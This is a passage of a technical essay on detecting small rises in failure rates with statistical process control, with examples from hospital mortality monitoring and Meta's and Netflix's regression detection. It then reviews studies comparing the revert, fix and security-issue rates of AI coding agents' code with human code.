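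*Using SPC in Healthcare* concludes that if investigators find no credible explanation, the signal must have been false. This seems wrong for the kind of failure AI causes, because a slight increase in many ordinary mistakes may leave nothing for an investigator to find. It is better to keep monitoring the failure rate. If the rate is still 4%, the chance of another signal in the next ten weeks is about 2%. If the rate has risen to 5%, the chance is 37%, and at 6% it is 94%. A second signal is therefore strong evidence of a real rise, but ten weeks without one don't rule out a small rise.

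### When a company has hundreds of charts

Charts are now cheap to make. In one test in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), an AI agent charted a factory's defect rate, ran several other statistical tests and wrote a report for 43 cents. A company can afford a chart for every team, tool and type of failure.

If a company has 200 teams that each use the p-chart described earlier, it will get about 23 false signals of a rise every year even if nothing has changed in any team. Someone will probably find a plausible explanation for many of them. Bzik, a statistician, calls this "chasing statistical phantoms" and suggests wider limits for individual charts.

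The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more flexible and limits the expected share of flags that are false. For each team, an analyst calculates a p-value, the probability of at least as many failures as the team had if its failure rate hasn't changed. She then ranks the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.1 × 1/200, the second with 0.1 × 2/200, and so on. She finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, and flags that team and every team ranked before it. If the teams' failure counts are independent, on average no more than 10% of the flags in a given week will be false.

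If only one team has an unusual week, this method flags it at 37 or more failures. But if five teams have 34 or more, it flags all five, because so many high counts are unlikely to be chance. When nothing has changed on any team, the company will have a false flag in at most about one week in ten.

*Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates* used the method on British data from 2004 to 2012, checking many brands of artificial hip every quarter for high rates of repeat surgery. The method identified three poorly performing brands of one component, and two poorly performing combinations of components, before the national registry did.

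The higher limit again means a longer wait. If only one team's failure rate rises to 5%, that team will take about 80 weeks on average to reach 37 failures, compared with 22 weeks to reach 34. But companies usually give the same AI tools to many teams, so the company should also chart all the teams together. With 100,000 changes a week, the upper limit for the combined chart is about 4.2%. Even if clustering made the limits three times as wide, a rise to 5% across the teams would exceed the upper limit in almost any week.

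## Cumulative charts and sequential tests for small, lasting rises

A p-chart treats each week separately, so ten slightly bad weeks in a row may never cause a signal. A cumulative chart adds up the results across weeks. For a team that releases 500 changes a week, the cumulative chart signals a rise in the failure rate from 4% to 5% after about 8 weeks on average, compared with 22 for the p-chart, with no more false alarms. Hospitals have tried such charts on real deaths, and software companies use related methods to check new releases. But every method needs enough failures to analyze. To tell whether AI-assisted changes fail a quarter more often than human ones, a team needs about 600 failures, which could take decades to collect if it counts only severe ones.

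### Adding up the evidence

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It compares two explanations of the same data. In this example, either the failure rate is still *p*₀ = 4%, or it has risen to *p*₁ = 5%.

A failed change is 5/4, or 1.25, times as likely under the second explanation as under the first. A successful change is 0.95/0.96, or about 0.99, times as likely. To combine the evidence from many changes, the team could multiply these ratios together, but it is easier to add their logarithms. Each change then has a weight:

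*w* = ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) ≈ +0.223 after a failure

*w* = ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) ≈ −0.0105 after a success

One failure therefore counts for as much as 21 successes. The chart shows a running total *S*, which starts at zero and changes after every release:

*S* = max(0, *S* + *w*)

The chart signals when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. While the failure rate is 4%, the weights average about −0.0011 per change, so the total stays near zero most of the time. If the rate rises to 5%, they average +0.0012, and the total climbs.

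The total can't go below zero because a good record would otherwise hide a later rise. Without this floor, a year of 26,000 changes at a 4% failure rate would bring the total down to about −29. If the failure rate then rose to 5%, the total would take more than another year to climb to 6. The floor also helps the team investigate, because the last time the total was at zero is a reasonable estimate of when the rise began. The team can compare that estimate with the date it switched to a new model.

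### How fast it works

Suppose the team sets the threshold at 6. At a failure rate of 5%, the total takes an average of about 4,200 changes to reach it, or a little over eight weeks. Dividing 6 by the average gain of 0.00121 per change gives about 5,000, but the total rises faster than that because the floor cancels some of the early dips.

The average number of changes between false alarms is roughly

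(*e*^*h* − *h* − 1) / *d*

where *d* is the average loss per change at 4%, about 0.00113. This gives 352,000 changes. It is slightly too low, because the failure that sets off the alarm usually takes the total a little past the threshold, by about 0.08 on average. Using 6.08 instead of 6 gives about 380,000 changes, or almost 15 years.

That is more caution than the p-chart offers. Lowering the threshold to 5.5 gives both charts the same rate of false alarms, which makes for a fairer comparison:

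| Chart | Average time between false alarms | Average wait, rise to 4.5% | Rise to 5% | Rise to 6% | Rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-chart | 457 weeks | 80 weeks | 22 weeks | 4.0 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 5.5 | 460 weeks | 25 weeks | 7.6 weeks | 2.9 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 6 | 760 weeks | 29 weeks | 8.4 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 1.4 weeks |

The CUSUM's advantage is largest for small rises and disappears when the failure rate doubles. If the rate rises to 5%, about 40 extra failures occur before the lower-threshold CUSUM signals, compared with about 110 before the p-chart does.

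However, the CUSUM also accumulates any error in the baseline estimate. If the true rate has been 4.35% all along, which is possible even with a 25-week baseline, a CUSUM with a threshold of 5.5 will give a false alarm about every 47 weeks, while the p-chart will give one only about every two and a half years. Clustered failures are also a problem. If one broken component spoils ten changes in an afternoon, the total jumps by 2.2, which is 40% of the way to an alarm.

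An alternative is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which S. W. Roberts proposed. Each week the team calculates

new average = 0.1 × this week's failure rate + 0.9 × old average

The latest week counts for 10% of the average, and the week ten weeks before it counts for about 3.5%. Averaging smooths out much of the chance variation, so the upper limit can be about 4.6% instead of the p-chart's 6.6%. The chart then takes about nine weeks to signal a rise to 5%. The EWMA detects such a rise about as fast as the CUSUM and is easier to explain to a manager because its line shows a failure rate.

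### Adjusting for each patient's risk

Both charts assume that every opportunity carries the same risk. That is clearly wrong for surgery, where one patient may be young and otherwise healthy and the next old and diabetic. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, changed the CUSUM's weights to allow for this. They wanted to detect a doubling of the odds of death, where the odds are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. For a patient whose predicted risk is *p*, the weights are

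*w* = ln(2/(1 + *p*)) if the patient dies

*w* = −ln(1 + *p*) if the patient survives

They tried the method on 6,994 heart operations at one British center between 1992 and 1998. Within 30 days, 461 patients (6.6%) died. They used the first two years of data to build a formula for predicting each patient's risk from a standard score based on age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors. The predictions ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

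The death of a patient with a 2.5% risk adds 0.67 to the total. If the risk is a little over 50%, a death adds only 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. Deaths among difficult cases therefore raise a surgeon's total less, and survivals lower it more.

Only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients died, and in March 1995 an unadjusted chart signaled that the trainees were unusually good. A few months earlier, an experienced surgeon's chart had signaled an unusually high death rate. Both signals disappeared with the adjusted weights, which accounted for the trainees' patients being healthier.

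Even the adjusted comparison may make the trainees look better than they were, because a senior surgeon took over any operation that ran into serious difficulty, and the case then counted as the senior surgeon's. Software records will have the same flaw if programmers take over tasks that a coding agent has botched and submit the result as their own.

The choice of weights also affects how quickly a chart detects a rise. With a false alarm every 9,600 patients on average, the risk-adjusted CUSUM took about 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death. A simpler chart, which added up the differences between actual and predicted deaths, took 485.

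### Would a chart have caught Bristol and Shipman?

Two British scandals gave statisticians a hard test of these methods. In both, deaths continued for many years before anyone stopped them.

The first was at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where babies died after heart surgery more often than at similar hospitals. For the public inquiry, Spiegelhalter (1999) reviewed the available data on Bristol and other specialist centers between 1984 and March 1995. The sources were inconsistent and of mediocre quality, according to *Commissioned Analysis of Surgical Performance Using Routine Data*, but they agreed well enough to establish that too many children under one had died after open-heart operations. The inquiry put the excess at 30 to 35 deaths between 1991 and 1995.

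The second was the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester who murdered patients by injecting them with diamorphine. The inquiry into his crimes had confirmed 215 victims by 2004 and considered another 45 probable. Most were older women, and each death looked natural on its own. But by the time of his arrest in 1998, Shipman had signed certificates for about 224 more deaths of patients over 64 than other local doctors' records would predict. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) point out in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that this statistical estimate nearly matched the number of victims over 64 whom the inquiry later confirmed individually.

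Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, asked when a chart would have signalled a problem. They used a method closely related to the CUSUM, but with an upper and a lower limit instead of a floor at zero. Reaching the upper limit is evidence of a raised death rate, and reaching the lower limit is evidence that the rate is normal.

The test could have signaled a problem at Bristol after a national register of heart operations for 1991 was published. For Shipman, it could have signaled in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors he was compared with. A woman he killed in January 1986 was the 65th of his 215 confirmed victims, so an alarm at the end of 1985 could have prevented about 150 murders. An alarm in 1997 would have come only a year before his arrest.

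Nobody had the data at the time to run such a chart on family doctors. Finding a signal in the records of a known murderer is also much easier than deciding which of many signals to act on. A team at Imperial College London later ran the charts on 1,009 family doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999. The charts of 12 doctors signaled, including Shipman's. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

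If the charts had flagged the same share of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, Shipman would have been one of about 300. Investigating 300 doctors is feasible, and Spiegelhalter and Best thought this kind of monitoring could work as a first screen. But an investigator who assumed that a flagged doctor was a murderer would nearly always be wrong. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjusting for patients' ages, so the team also had to widen its allowance for ordinary variation.

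Shipman's case is only partly encouraging for detecting AI-related failures. He murdered enough patients to visibly raise the total number of deaths, but a coding agent that makes a team's failures slightly more common would be much harder to detect.

### Alerts in English hospitals

Researchers at Imperial College London have run CUSUMs on current data from English hospitals since 2007. Every month, they compare deaths with predicted deaths in 122 groups of patients, each with a particular diagnosis or operation. They set the threshold so that any one chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in 12 months. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts up to October 2016, or about 90 a year.

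The system covers about 135 hospital organizations, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. Each has 122 charts, and the total of about 16,500 charts should produce about 16 false alarms a year by chance. If the risk predictions are sound, chance accounts for fewer than one alert in five.

Most of the other alerts must have had some cause, though not necessarily bad care. Cecil and colleagues examined 154 alerts that the national regulator had asked hospitals to investigate. The hospitals found care that could be improved in 69% of them and problems with diagnosis coding in 50%. They thought failings in care might have affected patients' outcomes in 25%. Nobody reviewed a comparison group of cases without an alert, and a careful reader of two dozen patient files can probably find something to improve at any hospital. The 25% is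 therefore more informative than the 69%, although the hospitals were judging their own care.

The charts signalled quickly, but the follow-up was slow. After a chart crossed its threshold, hospitals waited a median of 15 weeks for the letter notifying them, and investigations that included a review of patient files took a median of a year. A software team that took this long would have replaced its coding agent before finishing the investigation.

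### Netflix and the problem of looking too often

A software company can run the old and new versions of a product side by side, which hospitals can rarely do. In a canary test, a small share of users get the new version first, and engineers compare its errors with those of the old version.

Engineers want to watch the results as they arrive so they can withdraw a bad release quickly. But an ordinary statistical test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if they check the results once. A 5% chance of a false alarm rises to about 19% if they check ten times and stop at the first significant result.

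Michael Lindon of Netflix and Alan Malek developed sequential tests for error counts that keep the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level however often people check the results. In a simple case, two versions of the software serve the same number of users. If the versions are equally reliable, each new error is equally likely to come from either one. This holds at any hour, so the engineers don't need to know how the error rate varies over the day.

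If the new version causes 25% more errors than the old one, it will account for 5/9 of the errors from both. With weights calculated as in a CUSUM, each error from the new version adds 0.105 to a running total, and each error from the old one subtracts 0.118. If the total is allowed to fall below zero and the versions are equally reliable, the chance that it ever reaches ln 20, or about 3, is at most 5%. If the new version does cause 25% more errors, the total takes about 500 errors on average to reach that level.

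A CUSUM, by contrast, will eventually give a false alarm, even if that takes 15 years. It is suited to monitoring a process indefinitely, whereas a sequential test is suited to answering a single question, such as whether to keep a release. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* extends sequential testing to events such as crashes and calls to customer support.

A canary test covers one release at a time, so it can't directly show whether AI makes failures more common. But if a company runs these tests on everything it releases, the withdrawn releases are a good record of near misses, and the company can chart the share withdrawn like any other failure rate.

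### How Meta finds very small regressions

*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that monitors about 800,000 measurements, such as processor use and error rates, across hundreds of services. The system looks for regressions (changes that make the software perform worse) that nobody would notice, and can find an increase in processor use as small as 0.005 percentage points.

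Such an increase is invisible on one server, but Meta has millions of servers, and one platform alone has about 800 regressions a year. About a tenth of these regressions raise processor use by only 0.005 to 0.01 points, but together these small ones would have wasted about 4,000 servers.

The smallest difference that FBDetect can find is proportional to

√(variance / number of samples)

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many samples, so Meta also reduces the variance by measuring each small piece of a program separately. If a piece that normally takes 0.1% of processor time starts to take 0.105%, its use has risen by 5%, which is much easier to see than a 0.005-percentage-point increase in a noisy total. A team counting failures can similarly chart each type separately. If date errors double while other failures stay the same, the rise will be clear in a chart of date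 errors well before it is clear in the total.

FBDetect uses a CUSUM to find moments when a measurement seems to shift, then applies a statistical test. On Meta's largest platform for web code, this produced 3.96 million candidates in a month. Nearly all were temporary disturbances, such as a server failure or a surge in traffic. A filter that checks whether a shift lasts removed 99.7% of the candidates. Other filters removed daily patterns, merged duplicates, and discarded cases where programmers had only moved work from one part of a program to another. The system finally reported 217 regressions that month.

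Programmers gave a clear verdict on only 70 of the 217, confirming 49 and rejecting 21, which is a good result after so much filtering. It is much less certain how many real regressions the system missed. Yoon and colleagues checked it against the platform's four recorded performance incidents of 2023 and found that it had missed none it should have caught. But a regression too small for people to notice wouldn't have become an incident, so this check provides little evidence about how many of those the system missed.

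Tracing regressions to their causes was harder than detecting them. FBDetect suggested a cause for 75 of the 217 regressions, and in 71 of those cases the right change was among its top three suggestions. Programmers working by hand found the cause of only six more. Even at Meta, then, only about a third of the regressions were traced to a particular change, and anyone studying whether AI-assisted changes cause more regressions would have to work with that third. sysdesign-wiki's *FBDetect*, which summarizes a Meta post from April 2026, reports that the system now finds "thousands of regressions weekly" and can pass them to an AI system to fix. A company that automates repairs this way should keep counting them, so that regressions aren't forgotten once they are fixed.

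### How many failures it takes

Meta can find tiny regressions because it has almost unlimited measurements. Failures are scarcer, and their number limits how small a rise any team can detect.

Suppose a team wants to compare AI-assisted changes with an equal number of human ones. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there, in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of changes it needs in each group is about

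*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If 4% of human changes and 5% of AI-assisted ones lead to failures, the team needs about 6,700 changes of each kind. If it counts only severe failures, which follow 0.1% of human changes and 0.125% of AI-assisted ones, it needs about 280,000 of each.

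| AI raises the failure rate by | Changes per group, starting from 4% | Changes per group, starting from 0.1% | Failures in both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth | 39,000 | 1.6 million | about 3,400 |
| a quarter | 6,700 | 280,000 | about 600 |
| double | 550 | 23,500 | about 70 |

The last column hardly depends on how rare the failures are. Detection depends on how many failures the team has seen, and successes add very little. A team that releases 500 changes a week, half of them AI-assisted, would need about 27 weeks to detect a 25% rise in failures of the common kind. It would need almost 22 years to detect the same rise in the severe kind, while a company with 100,000 changes a week would need less than six weeks.

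These figures are optimistic because they assume independent failures, perfect labels, perfect tracing and groups of equal size. If only one change in ten is AI-assisted, the team needs almost three times as many changes in total.

The CUSUM needed only about 4,200 changes to detect the same rise because it assumes a known baseline of 4% and tests only for a rise over time, whatever the cause. Sequential testing can also save a worthwhile amount of data, but not enough to cut the time needed from 22 years to one. Against a known baseline of 4%, a one-sided test at a fixed time needs about 2,600 changes to detect a rate of 5%. With the same error rates, a sequential test needs on average about 1,600 changes if the rate is 5% and 1,200 if it is still 4%.

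Large increases in rare failures are easier to find. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a chart of newborns with low Apgar scores, which indicate poor condition at birth. The normal rate was 0.44%. In one year there were 27 cases, ten more than expected, and the chart signaled this rise of about 60%. A rise of a quarter would have meant only four extra cases, which could easily happen by chance.

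### Using minor failures to anticipate serious ones

A team that counts only severe failures will probably take too long to detect a small rise. If severe failures are a fixed share of all failures, say 1 in 40, a 25% rise in all failures means a 25% rise in severe ones, and the team can detect it with about one-fortieth as many changes by counting all failures. This is the main practical reason to count wrong labels, small bugs and quick fixes that nobody would otherwise write down.

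As with near misses in hospitals, the inference fails if the mix changes. Suppose 3.6% of a team's changes fail because of slips, such as a typing mistake, and 1 in 180 of those failures is severe. Another 0.4% fail because someone misunderstood what the software was supposed to do, and 1 in 5 of those is severe. Now the team adopts an AI tool that halves the slips and doubles the misunderstandings:

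| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Misunderstandings | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| All failures | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Severe failures | 0.10% | 0.17% |

The overall failure rate has fallen by about a third, while severe failures have risen by 70%. A manager who watched only the total would probably expand the use of AI. Counting the two types separately would reveal the problem, because misunderstandings are common enough to chart.

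Separate counts aren't enough if AI changes how much damage a mistake does. Someone who enters the wrong folder name on a laptop may lose an afternoon's work. A coding agent that makes the same mistake with access to live systems can delete a company's database. The number of wrong folder names might not change, but a larger share of them would end in disaster. Many teams also use the same few models, so one flaw can affect them all on the same day. A failure that is minor for one team may be serious when it happens everywhere.

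The team can't easily check whether severe failures are still 1 in 40, because distinguishing 1 in 40 from 1 in 32 takes hundreds of severe failures, more than it has. On its own, a team can notice only a large change in the share. For smaller changes, it has to rely on data from many teams or on reasons to think its minor and severe failures have the same causes.

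## Comparing AI-assisted changes with human changes

A rise in a team's failure rate doesn't show whether AI caused it. The most direct test is to compare AI-assisted changes with human ones from the same projects and the same months. Several such comparisons on public code have produced conflicting results. Changes by AI agents needed undoing or fixing about half as often as human ones in some comparisons and 1.6 times as often in another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how failure was defined and where the data came from. A basic weakness of these comparisons is that people choose what to give to AI, so the two groups of changes contain different work.

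### Who gets the hard tasks

Suppose a team makes 1,000 human changes and 1,000 AI-assisted ones, and gives AI most of the hard tasks:

| Tasks | Human changes | Human failures | AI-assisted changes | AI-assisted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 16 (2%) | 200 | 3 (1.5%) |
| Hard | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 64 (8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) | 1,000 | 67 (6.7%) |

AI fails less often than humans on both easy and hard tasks, but its overall failure rate is almost twice as high. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. For a fair comparison, the team can calculate what AI's failure rate would be with the human mix of tasks. That rate is 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.8%, which is lower than the human rate of 3.6%.

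In public projects, the bias may well be in the opposite direction. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that people mostly use agents for repetitive, well-structured tasks. The mix of tasks also depends on the agent. According to Khosravani and Mockus, 55% of Claude Code's commits mention fixing a bug, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects. New features make up a larger share of agents' pull requests, most of which come from tools other than Claude Code, than of human ones (43% compared with 29%).

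Reviewers' decisions also affect the comparison, because most studies follow only merged changes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimate that projects merge 84% of Claude Code's pull requests, about the same as for people, but only 43% of Devin's. Such studies therefore include only the Devin changes that reviewers thought good enough. That is the right group for measuring what reaches users, but it is little help in estimating how Devin would do without review.

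Some of the agents' changes also include human work. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) checked 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents and found that a person had made substantial changes in 28% of them. In practice, the studies compare people working with agents to people whose use of AI, if any, isn't visible.

### Adjusting for differences in the work

One remedy is matching, in which the team pairs each AI-assisted change with a human change of similar size, in the same part of the system and for the same type of task, and leaves out changes without a match. If AI never works on the payment system, human changes to that system are left out, and the comparison doesn't show how well AI would do there.

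Stratifying makes use of more of the data. The team sorts changes into groups, or strata, compares AI-assisted and human changes within each one, and combines the results. A common way to combine them is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(*a* × *d* / *n*) / Σ(*b* × *c* / *n*)

In each stratum, *a* and *b* are the AI-assisted changes that failed and succeeded, *c* and *d* are the human changes that failed and succeeded, and *n* is the total. In the example, the easy and hard tasks together give an odds ratio of (2.35 + 11.52) / (3.15 + 14.72), or 0.78, so the odds of failure are 22% lower with AI. Without strata, the odds ratio would be 1.92.

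Regression can take account of more factors at once. A typical model is

ln(odds of failure) = constant for the project + *b* × AI + *c* × ln(size)

where AI is 1 for an AI-assisted change and 0 for a human one. The adjusted odds ratio is *e*^*b*. The model needs less data than dozens of small strata would, but it assumes that size affects AI-assisted and human changes in the same way unless the team adds a term for the difference.

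None of these methods can correct for something the team didn't record. For example, if AI gets the hardest of the tasks labeled "hard", it will still look worse than it is. Randomly assigning tasks to AI or humans is the surest remedy, at least for tasks that either could do.

### When adjusting for size is a mistake

Adjusting for size when comparing AI-assisted changes with human changes may hide part of AI's effect on failures, because large changes fail more often and AI may be the reason a change is large.

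Suppose a team randomly assigns similar tasks to people or AI. Small changes fail 3% of the time and large ones 6%, whoever writes them. People solve 80% of their tasks with a small change, so their overall failure rate is 3.6%. AI writes longer code and solves only 30% of its tasks with a small change, so its failure rate is 5.1%. Comparing changes of the same size would show no difference in failure rates, even though giving a task to AI raises the chance of failure by about 40%.

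If people give AI the bigger tasks, however, the team should adjust for size. AI may also write longer code for the same task, and the finished code doesn't show how much of its length comes from each cause. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that a typical Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and a typical human one 52. Both causes probably contribute to that gap. A team can separate them only if it estimates the size of each task before deciding who will do it. Many companies already make such estimates when they plan work, which gives them an advantage over researchers studying public code.

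The same applies to anything else that happens during the work. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that, among agents' pull requests from the same project that changed the same number of files, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix later. The number of commits is a useful warning sign, but if an agent needs more attempts than a person at the same task, adjusting for it would remove part of the difference the team wants to measure.

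Dividing by size has a similar effect. Kraishan measured maintenance by counting later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, per 100 lines the pull request had changed. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but Claude Code's pull requests were also about ten times as large, which could account for nearly all of the gap.

### What counts as a revert

Kraishan's study covers 37,623 pull requests, 4,027 of them human, from the AIDev dataset. They date from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan followed the merged ones for 90 days and calculated how often a revert came after them:

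| Author | Share with a revert | Odds ratio against humans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| Human | 11.5% | |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |

Khosravani and Mockus report much lower rates. In their data, 1.1% of Claude Code's commits were reverted, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, the figures were 0.17% and 0.90%. Commits by OpenHands, another agent, were reverted more often than human ones, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%.

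The revert rate for human changes in the first study is seven times the 1.6% in the second, partly because a pull request can contain several commits. The definition of a revert probably matters more. Khosravani and Mockus don't explain how they identified reverts or how long they followed each commit. Kraishan looked for later commits to the pull request's most-changed file with a message that suggested a revert. Such a commit may have undone someone else's change to the same file. If 1% of all commits are reverts and a file gets 12 commits in 90 days, the chance of at least one revert is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, even if nobody undoes the original pull request.

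Much of Codex's advantage probably comes from the projects or files it worked on. Suppose that people really revert 5% of human pull requests. For the measured rate to reach 11.5%, unrelated reverts would have to affect nearly 7% of files. An agent working in the same projects would then score nearly 7% even if nobody ever reverted its work, which is more than Codex's 6.1%.

That is plausible because the human and agent pull requests were sampled differently. Kraishan took human pull requests only from the 810 projects that also had agent ones, and capped the number from each project. The revert rates for agents come from all 2,807 projects, without a cap. Only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from the 810 shared projects. Recalculating the table with only those agent pull requests would be a much better test.

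Devin's high rate is also less certain than it looks. The intervals assume that pull requests are independent, but Devin's are clustered by project. It opened an average of 27 per project in the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, so a few projects that revert often can raise its overall rate. If the interval were about two-thirds wider, it would include no difference between Devin and people.

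### Who makes the fix

Most faulty changes never lead to a revert, because someone repairs the code instead. Khosravani and Mockus therefore also looked at more than 60 million bug fixes by people. For each fix, they checked whether the previous commit to the same file came from AI. If AI makes 20% of a project's commits and causes bugs at the same rate as people, it should have made about 20% of these earlier commits. For Claude Code, the actual share was about a third of the expected share (a ratio of 0.33). The ratios were 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

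This is only weak evidence that AI causes far fewer bugs than people do. Khosravani and Mockus call it their weakest, because their archive is missing between 15% and 46% of recent commits, so the true previous commit is often absent. People also tend to return to files they have just been working on. A programmer who makes a change and corrects it an hour later adds a human fix after a human commit, and if agents mostly work in other files, their commits will rarely come just before a human fix.

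More seriously, the measure leaves out bugs that AI fixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* looked for fixes by humans or AI within 30 days. An AI judge, checked against human reviewers, decided whether each later pull request repaired the earlier one. By this measure, 3.68% of agents' pull requests needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% interval 1.10–2.39).

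People made 27% of the fixes to agents' work and 89% of the fixes to human work. If we counted only fixes made by people, about 1.0% of agents' pull requests and 2.1% of human ones would appear to need fixing. Agents' pull requests would then seem to need fixes about half as often as human ones, when they actually needed them more often. Khosravani and Mockus found similar ratios, so their result is compatible with AI causing more bugs than people do.

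The 1.62 may be too high. *Who Finishes the Job?* appears to have searched for fixes only among the pull requests in AIDev, which includes only a sample of the human ones, about eight per project. It would then have missed many fixes by people, most of them to human work. If it missed half of all the fixes people made, the difference would almost disappear, with corrected shares of roughly 4.7% for agents and 4.4% for people.

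The study also didn't adjust the comparison for the size or type of task. A programmer who uses an agent may merge its first attempt and correct it the next day, while one working alone might find the same mistake before merging. Only the agent's change then counts as a failure, even if the final code is identical.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used SZZ to trace bugs back to pull requests. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, taking equal numbers of each from every project in each of four periods. Agents' pull requests introduced bugs slightly less often in every period, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, and it was small even then. Other researchers had earlier tested the same tool and found that only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug. Errors of that size would hide a moderate difference in either direction.

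They also found that agents' pull requests introduced fewer bugs in the later periods, and suggested that this was because reviewers and AI models had improved. But there was less time to find bugs in the later changes before data collection ended in November 2025, which could also explain the decline.

### How long the code lasts

Other researchers measure how soon someone rewrites new code. People also rewrite good code to add features, so a rewrite doesn't necessarily mean the code failed. But this work includes the most thorough test so far of how a researcher's choices affect a comparison between AI and people.

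In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines of code from 215 projects. When they weighted each pull request equally, people were about 17% less likely at any given time to modify lines written by agents than lines written by humans. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they weighted each line equally.

They give an example of how much the choice between counting lines and counting pull requests can matter. A project has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each that nobody touches. The share of human code that has changed is 91% when measured by lines and 1% when measured by pull requests.

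In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same team (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then reanalyzed its data in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line that moves and whether to count edits that only change a name. Code from Copilot and other closely supervised agents lasted longer than human code in most of these analyses.

For Devin, the result depended on whether the analysis treated each line of code as independent evidence. When it did, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But one commit can modify hundreds of lines, so the lines aren't independent. After the team allowed for similarities within each project, only 3 of the 22 analyses still found a difference, no more than when it shuffled the labels at random. Kraishan's intervals for reverts also assume independence, but they treat pull requests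 as independent rather than lines, which is less of a problem.

Researchers can also easily misjudge why code was modified. Xia and Miller found that agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed 1.49 times as many corrections. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result on corrections depended on how they identified corrections. Keyword searches often disagreed with human judgment, while AI models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Their paper, *Will It Survive?*, describes how a search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched "Co-authored-by", the line that many AI tools add to their commits, so the label itself made AI-assisted commits look different.

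### Issues in the code, including security flaws

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* looks for problems in the code itself, without waiting for anyone to fix them. It covers 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 GitHub projects, up to March 2026. The researchers used static analysis tools, which check code for suspicious patterns without running it, on the files before and after each commit. They counted an issue as introduced by the commit if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. Then they checked whether the issue was still in the project's latest version.

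About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, with rates from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Of the 484,366 issues, 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't usually break it. Another 6% were likely errors, and 5% were possible security problems.

One of the errors is a good example of an ordinary failure. In a test script for Intel's RealSense cameras, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. The script crashed, and a maintainer added the missing definition three weeks later.

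Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% remained. The share was similar for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) and those less than three months old (21.3%), which suggests that developers remove most issues fairly soon and leave the rest for a long time.

The study has no human comparison group, because people may use AI without leaving a trace. It therefore can't show whether AI introduces more issues than people do, or whether 22.7% is unusually high. AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed, but people who add more code than they delete would probably also add more issues than they remove.

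The 28,931 likely errors came from only 1,650 commits, about 0.5% of the total, so an average per commit would be misleading. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues of all types by hand and found that 14% were false alarms.

The tools traced 22,687 security issues to particular AI commits. More than a third were places where a program builds a file path in a way that might let an attacker reach other files. These are only possible weaknesses, because the risk depends on where the path comes from. Some issues are clearly dangerous. In a Microsoft data tool, Copilot wrote a database query that inserted a table name supplied by the user, which could have let an attacker run their own commands. The code stayed in the project for several weeks.

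Kraishan compared AI agents with people on security, using a simpler search for risky patterns, and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Agents were less likely to leave passwords and similar secrets in the code (0.9% against 2.2%). Claude Code was the exception, with a risky pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests, about twice the human rate. However, its pull requests were also far larger, and the figure is based on only about 23 cases.

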